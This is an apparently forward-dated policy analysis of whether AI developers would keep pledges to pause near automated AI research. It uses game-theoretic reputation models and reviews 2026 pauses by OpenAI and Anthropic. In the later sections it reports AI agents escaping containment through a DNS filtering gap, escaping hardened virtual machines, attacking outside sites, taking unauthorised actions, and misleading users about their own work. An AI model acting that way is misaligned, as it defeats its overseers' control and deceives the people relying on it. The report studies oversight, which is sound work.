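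Any signatory could also undo the arrangement by leaving. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires three months' notice of withdrawal, which gives the other parties time to prepare. But when AI research is almost fully automated, a developer that left a pledge could get far ahead in three months. By then, the pledge would probably be weak unless signatories could see what the others were doing.

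In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) doubts that conditional promises are easier to obtain. He argues that they require companies to act on ambiguous evidence about what a rival is doing and why, which companies rarely do. He prefers that one developer stop first, using its own definition of a pause, move its researchers to safety work and products, and resume if nobody follows.

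A short trial pause needs much less trust than a full pause. In the assurance game, each developer would stop if it were sure that the other would. If developer A stops for a tenth of the planned period and B ignores it, A resumes and gets a payoff of −14.7, compared with the −13 that both get by racing. If B joins in at that point instead, A gets −3. The trial is therefore worthwhile if it has at least about a 15% chance of bringing B along, whereas stopping for the whole period required 94% confidence that B would stop too. This calculation assumes that B cannot build a decisive lead during the trial, an assumption that becomes less safe as research speeds up.

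### Evaluators who stay

A penalty deters a developer only to the extent that the developer expects to be caught. If outsiders would notice half of all breaches, the penalty K would have to be 40 to deter as much as a penalty of 20 that was certain to be imposed. Evaluators with continuous access raise the chance of detection, and they make it harder for executives to decide that research is 1.9 times as fast as normal when it is really twice as fast. They could also help with q, because rivals might believe an evaluator who reported that a competitor's training run had stopped.

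Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators inside the company, and that the White House accord signed by the main developers recommended similar steps. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the evaluators come from METR, SecureBio (which works on biological risks), and the consulting firm Accenture.

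Amodei modelled his proposed legal requirement on bank supervision, in which government examiners work on the premises of large banks. Under the voluntary version, Anthropic can end its evaluators' access whenever it likes, which a bank cannot do with its examiners. Ending access just before a threshold would probably make outsiders suspicious, so the evaluators' presence raises K somewhat even without a law. Anthropic could more easily let them stay but withhold what they found, as it withheld much of the evidence in METR's assessment of its research speed.

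Even examiners who cannot be removed may fail to act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems. AI evaluators with no authority to stop a training run would be in a weaker position. They would still be effective when a developer reached the threshold for pausing if they could report directly to someone with that authority.

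### What Amodei and OpenAI proposed in November

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published a five-part outline for federal legislation that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. As Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models and could block training as well as release. Evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model in research on its successors, and Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Finally, a company could not train or deploy a model beyond certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match.

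The waiting period is the part aimed most directly at recursive self-improvement. It would bind American rivals equally, which lowers q, and any fine attached to it would raise K. It is also much less restrictive than a pause, because the company can continue its research using its previous model. Suppose that model makes research twice as fast as the ordinary pace and the new one would make it 2.2 times as fast. A 60-day wait would then lose the company 0.4 months of ordinary progress, while stopping all research for the same period would lose it 4.4 months.

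A pledge to wait is easy to keep when the developer gives up little by waiting. If the gain from continuing, the loss to a rival and the harm avoided were all a tenth of what they are near the threshold, and the computers stayed busy so that F was zero, the reasons to wait would total 4.2 and the reasons not to would total 2.8. A developer would keep this pledge alone, even with K at 3, but the wait would avoid only a tenth as much harm. The developer would also lose more progress by waiting if models started to improve in larger steps. If the old model made research five times as fast and the new one made it ten times as fast, the same 60-day wait would lose ten months of ordinary progress.

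Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how AI may develop. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, because research continued with an AI model only slightly behind the newest one. Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two. The mathematician Olle Häggström supposed, optimistically in his own view, that six more generations of Claude would follow before AI reached the level he fears (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). If all work stopped for 60 to 90 days at each generation, the total delay would be 12 to 18 months, which is close to Amodei's figure. The kind of wait Amodei described, with research continuing, looks likely to fall far short of that.

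The outline leaves legislators to decide which models count as significantly more capable, when the waiting period starts and what penalty a company would face for ignoring it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) shows why these details matter. In its plan, the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact internal numbers, and the wait starts on that date. Any later change to the model would change the fingerprint, so the company could not test one version and use another. The rule covers a family of models as soon as any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. The plan still needs a numerical threshold for "substantially more capable", and it leaves open the penalty for classifying a model wrongly.

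The last part of Amodei's proposal is more ambitious. Parekh observed that the power to block training, combined with capability thresholds, comes close to requiring a licence to train. Amodei prefers thresholds to a cap on computing power because a company can earn permission to cross a threshold by making its models safer. CyberScoop reported his suggestion that Congress let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause is warranted. He has not said where the thresholds should be or how safe models would have to be to cross them.

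In its statement of the same day, OpenAI also asks developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, but it proposes no waiting period and, as Parekh noted, no role for government. Downes singled out perplexity, the measure OpenAI mentions for tracking progress. It is a precise, standard statistic for how well a model predicts text, but it is awkward for setting limits on how far AI may exceed people, because language models overtook people at predicting text years ago. It also doesn't show whether a model is dangerous.

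The standard of proof is equally unsettled. In September OpenAI described full safety cases, the structured arguments about risk used in the aviation and nuclear industries, as something to aim for, and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI would be hard. If developers cannot yet produce such a case, the November statement, read strictly, would require them to stop at the next threshold, but read loosely, it would let them continue with whatever evidence they had. OpenAI did not specify who would decide which reading applies. Until that is settled, the proposal adds only some embarrassment to K.

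### How durable a law would be

A statute is harder for a developer to undo than any private arrangement. Congress would normally need months to repeal one, though an agency with power to grant exemptions could release a company in days. But the United States has no such statute. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal AI legislation had largely stalled, with Republicans following President Trump's opposition to regulation. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but to pass a law they will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

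A state might act before Congress does. According to *We're Going to Send California 23,552 Calls To Delay Superintelligence* (Ben AI Safety, 2026), a campaigner's appeal for phone calls to legislators, proposals that reached the California governor's office on 18 November would cap recursive self-improvement and place auditors inside the companies. Congress could override such a law with a federal one, but Amodei opposes this. Mowshowitz quotes him as wanting any federal bill to be mainly a minimum that states may exceed, and as insisting that compliance should not shield a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Preserving lawsuits matters for s because a company that may have to pay for a disaster has a selfish reason to count more of the harm.

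A law also shifts the problem of time inconsistency to the government. A president who signed a waiting period into law in 2027 might face requests from American companies for an exemption in 2028, with a Chinese developer a few months behind. The waiting period would lower the part of q that comes from American companies but not the part that comes from abroad, which is one reason Lifland wants an international agreement. If foreign rivals kept q at 10%, the smallest fine that would make the developer in the example wait would be 3 units, or $225 million, on top of its existing penalty. Ordinary legislation could set a fine that large, though it is 225 times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

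### Exceptions that cost something

A mechanism that binds a developer to its pledge can also force it to keep a pledge that turns out to be mistaken. If an unbreakable contract had required Anthropic to pause at its original threshold for models that could copy themselves, the company might have had to stop over a capability that it soon no longer treated as a reason for stronger safeguards. A fixed pledge could also keep a safer model out of use while someone else's system was causing harm. Holden Karnofsky thinks nobody can describe in advance when a developer would be right to pause alone, which is a reasonable objection to rules without exceptions.

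Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) starts from Rogoff's strict central banker and lets the government overrule the banker, but only by accepting a penalty. In ordinary times, overruling isn't worth the penalty. In a severe crisis it would be, so the banker changes policy just enough to avoid being overruled. Lohmann found that the best penalty is above zero, so that the banker has some real independence, but finite, so that the country isn't stuck with the banker's preferences in a disaster.

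The same reasoning gives a range for K. Near the threshold, continuing is worth 20 more to the developer than stopping, before any penalty. Suppose that another company's AI is attacking hospitals and power grids, and that using the new model would prevent expected harm of 50. The developer counts 40% of that, which adds 20, so continuing is worth 40 more than stopping. A penalty of 30 would hold the developer to its pledge in the first case and release it in the second. With a penalty of 3 it would continue in both cases, and with a penalty of 100 it would stop in both.

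Developers' own exceptions are much too easy to use by this standard. OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions of its rival clause, and it has to do little more than announce that it is using the clause. The emergency exception in annawang's plan is narrower. An auditor could release one named version of a model early, but only to respond to a specific incident, and the body that sets the standards would then confirm or revoke the permission. A developer could also penalize itself each time it used an exception, for example by forfeiting part of a deposit.

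In Lohmann's model, the government incurs a penalty even when it is right to overrule the banker. If justified exceptions carried no penalty, a developer would have an incentive to describe its ordinary temptation as an emergency, and the evaluators would have to judge the claim while the company was losing ground. Penalizing justified exceptions may still seem unfair to a company facing a real emergency. The penalty must also keep pace with the gain from continuing. If G rose by 15, continuing would be worth 35 more than stopping on an ordinary day, and a penalty of 30 would no longer be enough to make the developer keep its pledge.

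## What earlier conduct can and cannot prove

No frontier developer appears to have adopted a commitment device strong enough to hold it to a long pause near full automation. People must therefore judge whether a developer would stop by its past conduct, when it was under less pressure than it would face at the threshold. In the numerical example, the reasons to continue add up to 5 when the threshold is far off and 32 when it is near. This report calls a developer that would still stop at 32 a keeper and one that would not a breaker, but both stop at 5.

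Much of the public record comes from the easy end of that range. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers applied stronger safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their new models had crossed a threshold. Their policies required this, but they could comply and keep building. Older promises were even easier to keep. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on their promises to the American government. Twelve got credit for advancing AI safety research, but only five for reporting safety evaluations.

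### Signals that a breaker would not copy

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a university degree could be evidence of ability even if students learned nothing useful. If able people find a degree easier to get than others do, the others may decide not to get one, and employers can then treat it as a sign of ability. The degree is a costly signal because less able applicants would find it too much effort to get.

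A pledge to pause is close to cheap talk on the day a developer makes it. The lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) formally distinguish cheap talk from Spence's kind of signalling. In cheap talk, the sender's payoff is U(t, a), where t is what only the sender knows and a is what the receiver does in response. The message doesn't directly affect the payoff, so lying carries no penalty of its own. In Spence's kind, the payoff also depends on the message, and economists normally assume "single crossing", which roughly means that sending a stronger signal is always more worthwhile for one kind of sender than for the other. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) argues that an AI company's statements of ethical commitment cannot serve as signals by themselves, and suggests asking how hard it would be to send a signal without doing what it stands for.

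A sacrifice does not prove that a developer is sincere if a developer that plans to break its pledge would also make it. In the numerical example, where being believed is worth 25, a developer that breaks its pledge ends up with 22 and one that keeps it ends up with 5. If both gave up 10 units in a conspicuous show of sincerity, the first would still be 12 ahead, while the second would be 5 behind and would have done better to promise nothing. Patell and Guest reach the same conclusion about countries. An aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does, so it will accept any burden that falls equally on both.

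The result depends on why the keeper keeps its word. The figure of 5 is for a developer that weighs the money and the danger as the breaker does but cannot bear to break a promise. A developer that counted all the harm would get 23 from pledging and stopping, so it would outbid the breaker by only 1.

The cost has to fall mainly on a developer that later breaks its pledge. Patell and Guest think costs that a state can recover by behaving well are more promising than money it has already spent. A developer that deposited 10 units and got them back by stopping would still end up with 5. One that broke its pledge would end up with 12, so a deposit of that size would not prevent it from doing so, but it also would not discourage a developer that intends to keep its pledge from making one.

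### What outsiders learn from a long record

Economists have studied a similar puzzle about a chain store that operates in many towns. A competitor in each town decides in turn whether to open. The store would lose money by fighting a price war in any one town, but doing so might deter later competitors. Reinhard Selten pointed out that the store has nobody left to deter when it meets the last competitor, so it will give in. Since everybody knows that, the store gains nothing by fighting the competitor before, and the same reasoning rules out a price war in every earlier town.

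*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) showed that a small doubt changes the outcome. Suppose the competitors see a 10% chance that the store enjoys price wars, and each would gain half a unit by entering if the store gave in and lose half a unit if it fought. An ordinary store would fight every competitor until only four were left. From there it would sometimes give in, and it would never fight the last one. If it gave in once, every later competitor would know it was an ordinary store and would enter.

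An ordinary store would certainly fight the early competitors, just as a store that enjoyed fighting would. So the competitors' estimate of the probability that the store enjoys fighting stays at 10%, whether they have watched two price wars or ninety. It first changes when four competitors are left. Some ordinary stores would give in at that point, so a fight raises the estimate to 12.5%.

*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) applied this to a board that picks someone for a post, such as chairing a trade union club, in each of five terms. The board thinks there is a one in three chance that the more effective candidate shares its aims. If he does not, he still follows the board's preferred policy for three terms to keep the job, follows it in the fourth with a probability of one half, and does as he likes in the fifth. After three good terms the board's confidence is still one in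 three, because he would have acted the same way whatever his aims. A good fourth term raises it to one in two. The board gets at least three terms of good work from him in either case, so concern for reputation can discipline someone for years even if their conduct reveals nothing about their aims.

*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) found that a good reputation is worth more to a firm the longer the firm expects to use it and the more weight it gives to the future. A developer in 2023 could expect to need its reputation for years to recruit researchers and reassure officials, so a developer that would later break its pledge had almost as much reason to behave well as one that would keep it.

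*A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) points out that someone may also have a reputation for honesty rather than for doing a particular thing. It gives the example of the investment bank First Boston, where an executive broke a promise of high bonuses in the early 1990s and key staff left for Merrill Lynch. In the paper's model, a reputation for honesty can be valuable when others are unsure which options are open to the promiser, since an honest person can announce whatever is feasible at the time. Anthropic's open repeal of its promise in February 2026 was clearly bad for a reputation for pausing, but it did less damage to a reputation for announcing what it really intends. That may make the company's next statement of its plans easier to believe, but it doesn't make a pause any more likely.

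### Waiting until the stakes are high

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considered someone who must decide whether to trust a partner whose motives are uncertain. The partner can show reliability only through actions, by giving accurate and valuable information or performing useful services. A friend does this anyway, but an enemy may also do it to become credible, and at some point the enemy gains more by exploiting that credibility than by keeping it.

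As Morris (2001) summarises this research in *Political Correctness*, a good adviser always tells the truth, while a bad one sometimes tells the truth to build her reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe the usual pattern as a period of building trust followed by exploitation that destroys it.

How much earlier good conduct proves depends heavily on the order in which the stakes arrive. Suppose a client faces three decisions, worth 1, 3 and 20 to whoever can steer them, and has an adviser who may be a friend or an enemy. An enemy can betray the client only once, because the client will then stop listening, so he gives honest advice on the first two decisions and lies about the third. Before the third decision, the client has seen the same honest advice a friend would have given. If the decision worth 20 had come first, an enemy would have lied at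 once, so honest advice on it would have nearly proved that the adviser was a friend.

As automated AI research approaches, developers face low-stakes decisions before high-stakes ones. A developer can publish tests, add filters and delay a product for a week while it would gain little by breaking its word. It would gain the most near the end, when automated AI research is close. A developer that intends to break its pledge at that point has good reason to behave well until then, so a clean record is weak evidence that a developer will pause.

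Sobel's theory also explains why partners can cooperate for a long time without a binding contract. In *Starting small to communicate*, Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) studied how two partners should spread the stakes over time. In their model, an adviser knows the facts and a decision-maker, who may be secretly biased, chooses what to do. If the possible bias is large, the adviser does best to start with minor decisions and move on to bigger ones, because a biased decision-maker then behaves well early on to get good advice later.

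One example from Atakan and colleagues has ten decisions and a partner who is 90% likely to be strongly biased. Each decision counts for four times as much as the one before, so the tenth carries 75% of everything at stake. The adviser's confidence that the partner is unbiased stays at 10% through the first six good decisions, then rises to 12.5%, 25% and 50% over the next three. So the adviser makes good use of an unreliable partner for nine decisions, but goes into the tenth, which matters most, only 50% confident that the partner is unbiased. Starting small is a sensible way to deal with someone you can't trust, and people do choose it in the experiments the paper cites, but it works less well if the last decision could be catastrophic.

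A sender that deceives people can later regain their trust. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) describes a rule under which a sender tells the truth until trust reaches an upper level, deceives until trust falls below a lower one, and then rebuilds it. If those levels were 70% and 40%, a sender that people trusted at 55% could be telling the truth or deceiving. Similarly, a developer that loosens a promise and then behaves impeccably for a year may have reformed, or it may be rebuilding the trust it needs to loosen another.

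### When a good name stops being useful

A reputation is valuable because other people will keep deciding whether to deal with you. In the last period of Morris's model, the adviser has no reason to protect her reputation, so a bad adviser pursues her own aims. *Le Bureau des Légendes*, a model of double agents who serve two rival intelligence agencies, finds that these arrangements always collapse eventually, partly because trust unravels as a known end approaches.

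Crossing the threshold could be a last period of this kind. A developer whose AI soon outclassed everyone else's might no longer need the trust of researchers, customers and officials. Suppose the trust it lost by breaking its pledge would be worth 30 to it if the world went on much as before, and nothing if continuing gave it a decisive advantage. If it puts the chance of that advantage at d, the penalty K is 30 × (1 − d). The developer in the example stops only if K is at least 20, which means d must be one third or less. At 50%, K would be 15 and it would continue.

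Its leaders' private estimate of that chance may therefore matter as much as their character, and outsiders can't observe that estimate. It is also unclear whether such an advantage is possible. Patell and Guest call the capabilities behind it speculative, and think that even a dominant state would lose something by destroying its reputation. A company is more exposed than a state, because courts can fine it and its staff can leave. If several developers reached the threshold within months of each other, they would probably all still need customers and permission to operate.

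The gradual rise in research speed may also help. Selten's argument depends on everyone knowing which competitor is the last. A developer that intends to break its pledge but can't tell which month will be decisive might behave well for longer, for fear of breaking it too soon, though the same uncertainty makes it easier to break the pledge unnoticed.

Patell and Guest point out another problem, which they call type shift, that most models of reputation leave out. In these models a friend stays a friend, but real leaders change, and even the same leaders may want different things once much more power comes within reach. A perfect record may then reflect leaders or aims that the company no longer has.

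### Putting numbers on the evidence

Suppose outsiders think a developer is as likely to be a keeper as a breaker, and then see it make a low-stakes pause, such as a week's delay. If 90% of keepers and 70% of breakers would make that pause, the probability that the developer is a keeper rises from 50% to 90 / (90 + 70), or about 56%.

Now suppose the developer does something that 60% of keepers would do but only 10% of breakers would. Out of 100 keepers and 100 breakers, 70 developers would do it, and 60 of those would be keepers, so confidence that the developer is a keeper rises to 86%.

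| What outsiders watch for | Keepers who do it | Breakers who do it | Confidence if the developer does it | Confidence if it does not |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cheap pause | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| Costly act | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

The major sacrifice is much better evidence than the easy pause, even though fewer of the developers who would keep their pledge would make it. Those developers are 6 times as likely as pledge-breakers to make the sacrifice, but only about 1.3 times as likely to pause when it is easy. Outsiders should therefore multiply their starting odds that a developer will keep its pledge by 6 after the sacrifice and by about 1.3 after the easy pause. Someone who began at 20% would reach 60% after the sacrifice and 24% after the easy pause.

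Nobody can yet measure these rates, because no developer has had to choose whether to keep its pledge at full automation. The results are sensitive to them. If 30% of developers that would break their pledge would still perform the act, instead of 10%, confidence would rise to 67%, not 86%. The figures are useful mainly for asking how many of these developers would have done the same when one behaves well.

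Repeated pauses that each require little sacrifice are weaker evidence than they seem, because they may all have the same motive. If a developer that plans to break its pledge eventually pauses the first time to protect its reputation, it would pause the next six times for the same reason. Starting from 50% confidence that a developer will keep its pledge, seven such pauses should therefore raise confidence only to about 56%, the same as after one. If each pause were separate evidence, seven would raise it to 85%, nearly as much as one act that required a large sacrifice.

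### Five marks of informative conduct

Outsiders can learn most from an act that few developers would perform if they were going to break their pledge. The theory suggests that such an act requires a sacrifice, ideally a larger one for a developer that would break its pledge than for one that would keep it. The act also comes near the threshold, because in Kreps and Wilson's model behaviour begins to reveal something only when the end is close. Finally, it lasts while rivals advance, since the expected loss to a rival makes up 18 of the 32 reasons not to pause, and a pause that everyone shares leaves most of that untested.

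The fourth mark is that outsiders have checked the act. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to an insider whose information is imperfect. Investors cannot tell a lie from an honest mistake, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out. A developer's estimates of its own research speed are noisy enough to allow the same thing. If it reports a speed-up of 1.9 and METR later finds 2.1, the difference might be due to dishonesty or ordinary error.

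Finally, the act should be hard for the developer to reverse when the pressure rises. Most existing promises do not meet this condition. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the voluntary commitments of frontier laboratories as the weakest institutional design it examined, and notes that companies revise them unilaterally.

Few acts have all five marks. Here is how three hypothetical ones compare.

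| Hypothetical act | Costly | Near the threshold | While rivals advance | Checked by outsiders | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsed two-week stop | Slightly | If the developer does it late | Yes | If evaluators watch | No |
| Surrendering the power to amend the policy | Mainly for a breaker | Can come much earlier | If rivals keep theirs | Yes, from the legal documents | Yes, if an outside body must consent |
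| Six months without automated research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with access to internal records | No |

A developer could rehearse a pause by halting its frontier training for two weeks, as a fire drill. This would barely help outsiders tell which developers would keep their pledges. If research were moving at twice its ordinary speed, the developer would lose about a month of ordinary progress, and many developers that would break their pledges would accept that loss for the publicity. The drill is still a good idea because it would show more about whether a developer is able to pause. A company that has never stopped may not know which jobs to halt, who can give the order or whether its AI agents will keep running experiments, and willingness to pause is worth little without that knowledge.

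Surrendering the power to amend the policy comes closest to what Spence described. A keeper gives up an option it did not mean to use, while a breaker that an outside body can hold to its word gets 5 instead of 22. A developer can also do this years before the threshold, because the arrangement, unlike a good record, will still bind it then. But refusal would prove less than acceptance. A keeper might refuse because it worries that the pledge will turn out to be mistaken, as Karnofsky does about fixed rules for pausing unilaterally. And a breaker might accept if it kept control of the measurements used to decide whether the threshold has been reached.

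A developer that declined to use its best model for research while rivals used theirs would give up the same advantage that tempts developers to break a pause pledge. If the model doubled research speed, six months without it would mean losing six months' worth of ordinary progress. Outsiders would need to know that the model could have done the work, since a developer may also leave a model out of its research because the model is unreliable or computing power is short. They would also need access to internal records to check that the developer had kept its word. Such restraint would be strong evidence of how the developer has behaved under real pressure, but only moderate evidence of how it will behave under greater pressure, because it could start using the model again on any day.

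A less demanding act may be almost as informative. Suppose a developer's estimates of its research speed range from 1.8 to 2.2, its pledge takes effect at 2, and it announces that it has crossed the threshold. The announcement requires no sacrifice by itself, but it triggers obligations that the developer could plausibly have avoided. A developer that planned to escape its pledge quietly, by judging its models to be just below the threshold, would not make the announcement.

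All these acts would probably become weaker evidence once everyone agreed that they were signs of a developer that keeps its pledges. Rosenstock lists this among the problems of signalling, because people who know how others interpret a signal can aim for the signal instead of what it stands for. Morris found that honest people distort their behaviour too. In his model, a good adviser who cares enough about being heard in future avoids saying true things that a bad adviser would also say, and in the end nobody learns anything from either. Similarly, a developer that thought a particular pause was useless might take it anyway to avoid sounding like one that breaks its pledges, so outsiders would learn less from each pause.

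### Whether only the event could prove anything

A sceptic could say that a developer's earlier conduct doesn't matter, because no test resembles the real decision closely enough. Nobody has had to choose whether to pause at full automation, and a developer that intended to break its pledge, and was clever enough to be dangerous, would pass every earlier test.

This is right as a claim about proof, but people have to act before the event. A researcher choosing an employer, or a legislator deciding whether to rely on voluntary pledges, needs a probability now and would be foolish to treat 56% and 86% as the same. The difference can change a rival's choice. In the assurance game, a developer needs 94% confidence, or 81% if it can put its computers to good use, so 86% is enough only in the second case. If there were also a 20% chance that a keeper would turn into a breaker before the threshold,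 confidence would fall to about 69%, too low in either case.

A developer's first response to the event that triggers its pledge would not fully show whether it will keep the pledge, because it might halt on the first day and resume in the third week after seeing what its rivals had done.

Outsiders can also learn from bad behaviour, which the sceptic overlooks. In the example, accepting the easy pause raises confidence by only 6 points, from 50% to 56%, but refusing it lowers confidence by 25 points. Refusal is stronger evidence because nearly all developers would accept an easy pause, and one that would not give up 5 units to keep its word is unlikely to give up 32.

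Developers can break earlier commitments for innocent reasons. A company might ignore a rule it considers pointless and still stop when the danger is real, since the expected harm in the example triples as the threshold approaches. Some of the White House commitments didn't suit certain companies' roles, so a low score on them doesn't necessarily show bad faith. Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days late, but a developer that would keep its pledge to pause could easily have done the same. Outsiders should worry more if a developer rewrites a rule in the month when it would first have required a sacrifice, because fewer developers that would keep their pledges would do that.

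## The pauses and delays of 2026 as evidence

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made six decisions to stop, delay or hold back some of their most advanced work. No law required them to. President Trump said in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). These decisions are the closest thing so far to a real test of a pause pledge.

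### OpenAI's pause in August

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It reviewed each kind of work before allowing that work to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. When OpenAI described these measures on 18 August, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold. Smaller runs, other research, and work on customer products had continued, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

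OpenAI's second reason to slow down was its model Astra, which it said on 7 August might be Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. In the same framework, OpenAI promises to halt at Critical for AI research, so its response to Astra gives some idea of how it might keep that promise.

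OpenAI kept its promise on cybersecurity only loosely. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until the company could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research, but some Astra training and testing continued under the new controls. OpenAI could argue that it did not yet have to halt all development, because it had not established that Astra was Critical, and that the work it allowed had adequate safeguards. Someone who took "halt further development" literally would disagree. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement. The newsletter *OpenAI paces the frontier* had noted that Altman implied the pause might not affect the release.

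The pause could be short because engineers knew they needed stronger barriers around the models and closer monitoring, and they could build much of this in weeks. Nobody knows whether a comparable remedy would exist for a model that could do AI research by itself. If finding one took two years, the same promise would be far harder to keep.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. Its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and that expense will continue after the pause. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the attack. That estimate excludes lost research time, which was probably worth much more. At the rate of $75 million per unit from the data centre example, even $15 million is only 0.2 units.

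Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the attack. Neither appears to have confirmed what OpenAI stopped, or for how long.

### Anthropic had paused too

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic thought its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might call for a pause. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had already paused some training.

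Anthropic's models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped training unreleased models in its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises, for several weeks while it built a monitor for them. It also suspended some cybersecurity tests. By 1 September most of the training had resumed, though some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or a better monitor. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). METR agreed to review the incidents.

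The two companies' pauses probably overlapped, so OpenAI may have thought it was stopping alone when its closest rival had stopped too. An unannounced pause cannot give a rival the confidence it needs in the assurance game. Anthropic could not have been trying to impress anyone while it kept its pause to itself, but it had more to gain from publicity once it disclosed the pause. Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that by then the two companies appeared to be competing to look more attentive to safety, without slowing down so much that they lost customers.

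### The halt of 20 September

Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI paused again unilaterally before any such agreement existed.

On 20 September, an AI agent in training was doing a search task on a stored copy of the web and should have had no access to the live web. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the alarm reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

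OpenAI stopped that training run, then extended the halt to "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. In the statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it promised to keep them paused until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further. This halt was much broader than the August pause, although ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for other businesses continued as usual.

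The halt ended on 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). That was eleven days after the escape, but the complete halt may have been shorter because OpenAI at first stopped only the one run.

OpenAI also decided not to restart the run in which the agent had escaped. It planned a new one with more alignment training, even though the old run had already penalised such behaviour. The company later said that the halt had hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but it published no estimate of how much.

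If OpenAI's research was moving 1.9 times as fast as it used to, as METR estimated for Anthropic, stopping all of it for eleven days would have lost about three weeks of progress at the earlier pace. OpenAI's other research continued, so the halt itself probably lost less, though the abandoned run adds to the loss. The financial cost may also have been modest. Earlier that month, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, so it may have had a profitable use for some of the idle computers.

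OpenAI itself decided when the system was safe enough to resume, and no outside group appears to have tested it first. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that when OpenAI had its models attack its containment, they escaped from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to keep a program isolated), found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI does not claim that escape is now impossible.

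### The model OpenAI held back

While that halt was still in force, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but was reportedly worse in two respects: it was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

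OpenAI gave up a finished product weeks before its launch, which shows that it took its safety tests seriously. But an agent that misleads its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so a company with no interest in catastrophic risk might have held it back too. OpenAI could also do without the agent, because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month and by 18 November the company had published safety ratings for another successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

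Cancelling a release also has little to do with the danger that pause pledges about AI research address, which comes from using a model inside the company to build better ones. OpenAI moved its effort to developing the next, more capable models. It is unknown whether its researchers kept using GPT-6.1 Astra internally.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next generation of models in November. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. On 30 November, Amodei announced that pretraining would not begin until January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no safety incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by then.

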